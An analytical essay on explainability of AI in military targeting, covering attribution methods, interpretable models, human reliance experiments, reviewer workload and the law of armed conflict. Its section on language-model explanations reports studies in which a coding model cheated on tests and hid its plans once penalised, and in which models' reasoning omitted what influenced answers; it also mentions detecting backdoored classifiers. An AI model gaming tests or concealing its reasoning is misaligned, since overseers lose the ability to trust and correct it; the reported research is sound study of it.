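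Suppose a model scores phones using a single input, the number of calls they make at night. An explanation method that satisfies completeness must give that input credit equal to the phone's score minus the average score. If a phone that makes ten calls scores 0.40 and the average is also 0.40, the credit is zero, whether the model gives every phone 0.40 or gives 0.90 to a phone that makes 11 calls. An analyst who takes zero to mean that night calls don't matter would be right in the first case but badly wrong in the second.

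The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that every Shapley value misleads. These methods work well for simple linear models, and a user who knows more about the model can sometimes rule out the bad cases. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs. For the phone, that means scoring it again with nine calls and with 11.

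### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post hoc explanations. Rudin points out that a surrogate model cannot match the black box perfectly, because then it could simply replace the black box. If the surrogate matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

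A surrogate can match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she used, so a surrogate could imitate the model accurately with a rule based on race, even though the model has no such rule. Similarly, a surrogate for a targeting tool might indicate that the tool flags people for living in a certain district when it actually uses their phone contacts, most of whom also live there.

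Rudin also criticises saliency maps because they show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. A map that highlights a launcher's flank would look reassuring even if the network had learned to recognise a dent there.

Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates. It is weaker against a direct test, such as painting out the pipe and running the detector again, because the detector itself produces the new score. Rudin also accepts that explanations can expose some faults. She cites a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" printed on the images, which identified the type of machine, and says that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

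### Accuracy against interpretability

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated this trade-off with a graph that showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. The graph had no numbers on its axes and was not based on an experiment. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan suggests that belief in the trade-off may be one reason governments have emphasized explainability less since about 2023.

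Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful quantities, such as ages, dates and counts. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

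Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, produced a model with three rules:

- predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20;
- predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- predict one for anybody with more than three.

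COMPAS and the simpler model had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. This shows that COMPAS's 130 factors and trade secrecy did not make it more accurate, but it provides little evidence of what deep learning could add, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

CORELS chooses rules that minimise the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list of rules is a hard computing problem, and somebody first has to define meaningful inputs. An army that wants an interpretable ranking tool therefore has to pay for expert time that a black box would not require.

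Skynet's results do not show whether its random forest was more accurate than a good interpretable model would have been. The forest did far better than a simple average of the known couriers' features, but averaging is a crude method, and the NSA's slides include no test of a short rule list or a well-built scoring system. Seven known couriers were also too few for such a comparison to settle the question.

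For images, there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A decision tree cannot do much with 4,096 pixel values, and Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that designers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having the model compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones. A person may understand the comparison without understanding how the network measures similarity.

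Measured accuracy can also overstate how useful an opaque model is. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It correctly classified about 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. The model would have lost this advantage on messages from other sources. A model that scored lower on the test but used the content of the messages could have worked better in practice.

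### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and 2016 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's many alerts to pursue. Each system was supposed to give this user the reasons for its recommendations, its strengths and weaknesses, and an idea of how it would behave in future.

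Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. They followed three strategies: changing deep learning so that networks learn more understandable features, building interpretable models, and inferring an approximate model from a black box's behaviour, as LIME does. Charles River Analytics, for example, added and removed concepts a user would recognise, recorded the effect on the model, and turned the results into a narrative. The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work.

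Some of the tools also improved the models they explained. Guided Zoom, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the parts of an image behind a prediction with the evidence the network used during training, and changes the prediction if they do not match. According to Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, this raised accuracy on photographs of similar aircraft types from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, which removed about one error in nine. Accuracy rose from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. These gains are evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the model was still a deep network, and no analyst could trace every step from the image to the label.

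Another tool, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps people find poisoned classifiers, which are models that an attacker has trained to fail whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors. The work also showed that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the same weakness. An armed force that buys models or data from outside could use the tool to check for poisoning.

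The programme's psychology team was meant to produce a computational model of explanation that could have predicted how well an explanation would work, but it produced only descriptive models. DARPA also dropped its plan to test all the teams on common problems, so their results are hard to compare. About 12,700 people took part in user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, and the studies found explanations more helpful when the AI was wrong. DARPA's managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because a developer, an analyst and a commander need different explanations, and that measuring the quality of an explanation was still an open problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), published three years after the programme ended, argues that without a formal definition of a correct explanation, explanation methods are of very limited use for checking a model's quality.

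### A clear explanation of a bad rule

A model trained on little data may be easy to explain because it can rely on a simple coincidence in that data. In the earlier example, every launcher stood on a dirt track and every lorry on tarmac. A decision tree trained on those photographs might need to test only whether the ground is unpaved. It would classify every training image correctly and be easy to understand. A faithful explanation of a neural network trained on the same photographs could be just as clear.

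Radar images provide a real example. MSTAR is a collection of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, gathered in the 1990s. The vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but the grass differed slightly in height or moisture, and those differences happened to go with the type of vehicle. The test images came from similar scenes at almost the same angle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the correct label among them. They tested eight networks, including these four:

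| Network | Accuracy on test images | Credit to vehicle | Credit to shadow | Credit to background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AM-CNN | 97.2% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| A-ConvNet | 95.7% | 45% | 20% | 36% |
| ResNet50 | 98.0% | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 98.2% | 27% | 23% | 50% |

The most accurate of the eight networks relied most on the grassy background, which received half the credit for its output. An army that chose a network by its test score would have picked this one.

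Given the objections to Shapley values, these percentages alone would be weak evidence. But Li and colleagues also randomised the brightness of the background relative to the vehicle, so that it was no longer correlated with the vehicle type, and trained the networks again. The background's share of the credit fell, as it should if the networks had been using that brightness. The larger networks still relied on the background's texture. Earlier studies had also found that networks could identify the vehicle type better than chance from patches of background with no vehicle in them.

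When scarce data leave a model underspecified, an explanation may therefore distinguish a network that uses the launch tube from one that uses the track in the background, which a test score cannot do. An explanation cannot supply the missing photographs of launchers on tarmac, but once developers know what is wrong, they could mask the background or collect new images.

Even when an explanation shows the rule a model is using, the user has to recognise that the rule is bad. Most people would see that a dirt track is irrelevant, but few could tell whether a patch of radar texture is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading signals and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations failed to do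 so, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that assign credit to features also sometimes indicated a misleading signal in models that did not use one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed how that study measured success and argued that some of these explanations contain information about a model's reliance on spurious correlations, although people often cannot see it. If so, software that compares explanations across many images might detect what an analyst would miss in a single heat map, but an analyst in the middle of an operation would probably still be looking at just one.

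### Explanations from language models

Language models can generate plain-English explanations of their answers, but these may not describe the computation behind the answers, so they don't necessarily remove the need for heat maps and weights. This limitation applies both to replies to follow-up questions and to the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer.

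In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to some multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in 25 percent of these cases, and in that of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 percent. A staff officer could give such a hint by accident. If a request for an assessment mentions that the commander already suspects a farm, the model may lean towards that answer but cite only the drone imagery.

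Researchers can now trace part of a model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components that are easier to interpret and traced how one component affected the next. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate sum while another calculated the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

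The researchers could also check a trace by changing the components it passed through. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace passed through components that represented Texas. When the researchers swapped these for the components that represented California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is better evidence than a trace that merely looks right. However, they obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take hours of human work. The replacement components also only approximate the real model, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to them. A commander cannot yet expect this method to explain why a model left one report out of a summary of a hundred.

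An unfaithful chain of thought can still help reveal misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model read the reasoning of a second model that was learning to write code. The reasoning often contained open plans to cheat on the tests. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the second model learned to leave them out but kept cheating. A developer who trains a model to write acceptable reasons may therefore get them without better behaviour.

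OpenAI reported in December 2025, in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, that reading a model's reasoning was a better way to detect misbehaviour than watching only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The models OpenAI assessed included its own, and the assessment would have to be repeated for each new model because a different training method could make the reasoning less readable. Armed forces may also see less of the reasoning than developers do, since some companies give customers only a summary of the chain of thought, written by another model. An investigator might therefore receive only a summary of reasons that were already incomplete.

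## Do explanations help the people who must check the output?

An explanation helps if the reviewer makes better decisions with it than without it. The goal is appropriate reliance, where reviewers accept a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads reviewers to approve mistakes. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct outputs because they prefer their own judgement or a colleague's, even when the machine is more reliable.

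### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles as launchers or lorries, and 80 of the labels are right. Three reviewers check all of them.

| Reviewer | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Agreement with the detector | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| B | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| C | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

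B and C agree with the detector equally often, but B makes no mistakes and C makes 40. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are checking carefully or rubber-stamping.

Recording each reviewer's own judgement before showing the output is more informative. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators watching for cyberattacks on drones, uses two measures that do this. Relative positive AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who corrects 12 of 15 mistakes but keeps only 4 of 10 correct judgements scores 80 percent on AI reliance and 40 percent on self-reliance, which means they accept most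 of the AI's good advice but also much of its bad advice.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that participants who trusted the system more were better at accepting its corrections but worse at keeping their own correct answers.

### Experiments on explanations

In many early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their scores. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

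Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made the test fairer by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for book reviews, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers.

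| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People also shown the words supporting the AI's answer | 88% |

People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answer did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing its confidence on any of the three tasks. On one task, the difference was between 89 and 88 percent. The overall effect of explanations was small, but the effects were larger when the AI's right and wrong answers were considered separately. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, and lowered it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. On book reviews they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes.

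Participants liked the explanations more than their own task scores justified. On beer reviews, the best-rated explanations were partly written by a human expert, and 70 percent of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. An army that chose an interface by asking operators which one they found useful could pay for explanations that did not improve their decisions.

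Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference.

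When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI classified 73 percent of bird photographs correctly, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent, people 55 percent, and the combination 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. A skilled imagery analyst may therefore catch a detector's mistakes that a tired officer who has never seen the missile in question might miss.

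These experiments mostly predate recent language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found a similar pattern, in which people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding is exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. As in the early experiments, explanations can also produce such gains merely by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

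### Why a wrong answer can become more convincing

An explanation that supports only one answer draws attention away from evidence against that answer. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly calls a book review positive and highlights its most favourable sentence. A reader who stops there misses the negative ending. Similarly, a heat map over the pipe on a civilian lorry could keep an analyst looking at the pipe instead of the farm workers unloading it.

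People may also treat an explanation as a second piece of evidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked specialists to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust at 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with explanations, higher than their confidence in their own scoring (8.4). One participant wrote that "explanations were the confirmation for me". But an explanation generated from the same model and the same recording cannot confirm the output. The researchers concluded that some of this trust was misplaced.

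Understanding a system better does not necessarily protect its users. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, people with explanation interfaces felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance on it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to see how well the system was performing. It also cites a survey that found the results of such studies were often inconsistent.

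### Experiments on military decisions

Both kinds of misplaced reliance have contributed to deaths in war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot system's automated identification, together with a habit of leaving it on automatic settings, helped cause three deaths. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

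Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was correct.

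People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily automation bias. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

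Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier aircraft, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, while the comparison group did so 18.2 percent of the time. The cadets also responded more to the description of the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

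Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

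Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

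Neither aircraft experiment tested explanations, but *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, did. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explainable features reduced this aversion. A reader's comment on the blog describes these features as three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. If so, they were evidence about the target rather than an account of the model's calculation.

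This is the most relevant evidence for an operations room, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But reducing aversion to the machine's recommendations helps only if they deserve more trust. If a system mistakenly recommended bombing a clinic, rejecting the recommendation out of aversion would save lives. The abstract also says that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be valuable, but people can still approve a wrong target after thinking carefully.

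Users may also ignore the software. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put participants in simulated battlefield scenes where they had to decide whether to shoot, with or without AI labels on what they saw. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. This may not hold for an analyst looking at a blurred infrared image, who has little else to rely on.

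### Designs that could reduce over-reliance

Showing a confidence score is the easiest option, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment it worked as well as an explanation. It helps only if the score is well calibrated, and they had to correct their model's scores before showing them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 72-person study in which users' trust rose with the AI's stated confidence. Such a display would have made matters worse for the overconfident Air Force program described earlier.

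An interface can also show the analyst the photograph and each report's date and source before it shows the label "launcher" and the score. This order makes it harder to read the evidence as support for a conclusion already on the screen. However, the software still selects which evidence to display, so the analyst can't weigh any report it leaves out.

Forced independent judgement goes further by making the reviewer record an answer before seeing the system's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so they don't show how much it helps. The method gives an army a record of each disagreement and how the reviewer resolved it, but it takes longer and works only if a person can judge the evidence unaided. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, and participants had no reliable way to check the advice.

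The interface can also show evidence against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tested an "adaptive" explanation that highlighted evidence for two possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people who doubted a wrong answer still didn't know the right one. Doubt may be more useful in targeting, because a reviewer who can't tell whether a vehicle is a launcher can decline to approve the strike.

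Abstention means the system gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. In the beer-review task, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about. If it had abstained on those, its error rate would have been 4 percent on the remaining reviews, compared with 16 percent on all of them, but people would have had to judge half the reviews without help. The remaining mistake is the hardest to catch, because the AI made it with high confidence.

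### Minutes and reviewers

All of these designs take time. If n recommendations arrive per hour and each takes t minutes to check, reviewers have n × t minutes of work every hour. Dividing that total by the minutes one person can spend reviewing in an hour gives the number of reviewers needed.

Suppose a system produces 40 recommendations an hour, and each takes 15 minutes to check properly because the reviewer has to examine recent imagery, confirm the age of the records and look for civilians. Checking them all takes 600 minutes of work an hour. If each reviewer can concentrate for 45 minutes of each hour, the headquarters needs 14 reviewers on duty (600/45 = 13.3), or 42 to cover three shifts a day.

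An explanation changes the number of reviewers the headquarters needs on duty. It needs 16 if reading the explanation adds two minutes to each check, but only nine if the explanation leads reviewers straight to the doubtful record and saves five minutes. An experiment that measures only accuracy would not detect the time saved.

If only four reviewers are available, they can complete 12 proper checks an hour, and the backlog grows by 28 an hour. After eight hours, 224 recommendations are waiting. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut each check to four and a half minutes, which would make them less careful even if nobody told them to rush. Recommendations also tend to arrive in bursts, so a team that is large enough for the average load will still fall behind at the busiest times.

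Proper checks need not take many people compared with the rest of a campaign. The United States struck roughly 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of its Iran campaign. Checking each for 15 minutes would have taken about 500 hours, or seven reviewers on duty at all times, each checking targets for 45 minutes of every hour. The workload would be larger if the software also proposed many targets that commanders rejected. But headquarters may plan to do without these reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

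Adding reviewers also doesn't limit the number of correct recommendations. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) separates software's effect on human judgement from its capacity to increase the scale and speed of attacks on lawful targets. Even if reviewers caught every wrong target, a faster campaign could still kill more civilians near the correct ones.

### The 20-second claim

One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that checking a name marked by Lavender took about 20 seconds. At that pace, checking all 37,000 people it marked would take 206 hours, or less than three days for ten reviewers working eight hours a day. At 15 minutes a name, the same reviewers would need 116 days.

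The Israeli military says that its analysts must examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think that the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. Checks could have been that short even if commanders did set the confidence level, because a rule about how confident the system must be does not set how long a person should spend checking a target. However, one officer's account of his own work does not establish the average for the whole military, and his colleagues may have examined some of the names before or after him.

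If reviewers spent twenty seconds on some of the names, the check could have covered very little. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds to decide whether a beer or book review was positive, and about a minute to answer a logic question. Twenty seconds is long enough to confirm that a target is a man from a voice on a recording or a first name, but an explanation of why Lavender had marked him would have been useless to a reviewer with no time to read it.

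### From the laboratory to the operations room

The arithmetic of review time and the difference between agreement and accuracy apply in any setting. It is also reasonable to expect explanations to make some wrong outputs more persuasive to soldiers, since this happened on two quite different tasks. The effect could be much larger or smaller, because most participants in these experiments were not soldiers and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

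Feedback is an important difference between this experiment and military use. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, so people could learn when to distrust the AI. An officer, however, may never find out whether a destroyed vehicle was a launcher.

The error rate also differs. Roughly half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, while an operational tool may be right hundreds of times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A 12-minute survey also can't show how a reviewer's attention changes by the tenth hour of a night shift, or how a junior officer responds when the commander has already said that the target looks good.

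The aircraft experiments also measured only mistakes that people made by following advice, not omissions, such as failing to notice a vehicle because the detector had not drawn a box around it. Most explanations describe why the system flagged something, so they are little help when it misses a vehicle.

An armed force could measure some of this itself by inserting known wrong recommendations into long exercises, with and without explanations, and recording which ones its reviewers catch and how long they take. It would have to include plausible mistakes, such as a clinic that an old record still lists as a barracks, because reviewers who catch absurd errors may still miss the ones that kill people.

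## How do opacity and scarce data affect legal and moral responsibility?

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whether an analyst or a neural network proposed the target. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to two, with five abstentions, to affirm that international law applies to military AI (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*). States agree much less about what the law requires of a commander who receives a recommendation that nobody can explain.

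The main written rules on targeting are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran never ratified it and Israel never signed it. Its core targeting rules still bind these three states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, although the United States and Israel do not accept every detail of the treaty's wording.

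### The reasonable commander

The legality of an attack depends on what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available or reasonably obtainable at the time, not on the outcome alone. A strike that kills civilians can therefore be lawful if the mistake was honest and reasonable. An attack can also be unlawful because the commander made no effort to check the target, even if it destroys a real missile launcher.

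How certain a commander must be depends on the circumstances. Sari and Evans compare a headquarters that attacks a planned target at a time of its choosing with a patrol that fires back in an ambush, and expect much more certainty from the headquarters. No treaty sets the required certainty as a number, and Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Even if there were an agreed threshold, a score of 0.91 from a poorly calibrated detector would not show whether it had been met, because such a score is not a probability.

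### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attacking only combatants and military objectives (Article 48). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the commander must treat that person as one (Article 50). Article 52 adds a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian purpose.

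In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan considers distinction the area where targeting software has the most promise. Distinction requires the commander to know what an object is and sometimes how the enemy is using it. A missile launcher is a military objective by nature, so a reliable detector could provide most of what the commander needs to know. A barn is harder to classify because its status depends on what is happening inside it.

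Deciding whether a person is a lawful target is even harder. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51), and Sullivan notes that international law has no agreed definition of direct participation. Under a US naval handbook, combatants are to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts. A score for how closely a man resembles known militants does not establish that he belongs to their forces or is taking part in the fighting, and a commander who sees only the score cannot weigh the facts behind it.

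Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs.

Sari and Evans describe two ways to verify a target that an AI system recommends. The commander can rely on the system if there is good reason to believe it verifies targets to the legal standard, while still considering other available information. Otherwise, staff must review the output. If the model is opaque, they may have to gather and reassess all the reasonably available intelligence, which slows targeting to human speed. Sari and Evans write that a commander who does neither is doing "no better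 than flipping a coin". This comparison fits a tool whose accuracy nobody has measured, but not one with a long record of success in the same conditions.

Opacity alone does not make an attack unlawful. A commander can verify that a target is a launcher with a second photograph or a report from the ground, without knowing why the detector flagged it. Sullivan warns that verification is harder if the commander also lacks the information behind the recommendation.

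Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated (Articles 51 and 57). The commander has to estimate both and compare them, although they have no common unit. Software might estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plans and changes as the battle develops. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

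Sari and Evans accept that a system could estimate the number of civilians while the commander does the weighing. But the proportionality rule covers only expected harm. If the system wrongly reports that a building is empty and the commander believes it, the commander expects no civilian harm and has nothing to weigh. The only remaining safeguard is then the duty to check the report.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. Sari and Evans think people may delegate factual and even legal determinations to a machine if no rule forbids it and the machine performs well enough. The disagreement has little practical effect at present, because Sari and Evans doubt that current systems can assess proportionality, and the ICRC accepts computer analysis as an aid. If a future system made fewer mistakes than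 human reviewers in realistic tests, Sari and Evans's approach could allow an army to use its legal determinations, while the ICRC would still require a person to make them.

### A strike on a farm

Suppose a detector flags a vehicle beside a farmhouse as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.93. A colonel has ten minutes to decide whether to strike, and a drone could photograph the vehicle from another angle in three. The colonel approves it after one minute without asking for the photograph. The vehicle is a water tanker, and the strike kills the driver and a family of five. Engineers rerun the detector and get the same score, but they can't work out why it is so high.

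The contractor had tested the detector on 20 civilian lorries without a false alarm and told the defence ministry that none of the lorries was a farm vehicle. A procurement official approved the detector but left this warning out of the operators' manual. In the month before the strike, the colonel's superior, a general, received two reports that the detector had led to attacks on farm vehicles, and did nothing.

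The colonel probably breached the duty to verify the target because a second photograph was feasible. This breach does not settle whether anyone committed a crime or who else is responsible.

### Individual criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Article 30 defines intent towards a consequence as meaning to cause it or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The colonel honestly believed the tanker was a launcher, so the strike would probably not be a war crime under the Statute, even if the belief was unreasonable.

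Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In the Bemba case (2009), judges of the International Criminal Court read Article 30 of its statute as requiring near certainty about the consequence, which excludes recklessness. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander's criminal liability could therefore depend on how much they knew about the likely consequences.

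| What the colonel knew | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime if recklessness is enough? | Duty to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle was a water tanker | Yes | Yes | Breached |
| The detector often confused farm vehicles with launchers | Probably not | Possibly | Breached |
| Nothing about the detector's weakness, but a second photograph was available | No | Probably not | Probably breached |
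| A second photograph also seemed to show a launcher | No | No | Probably met |

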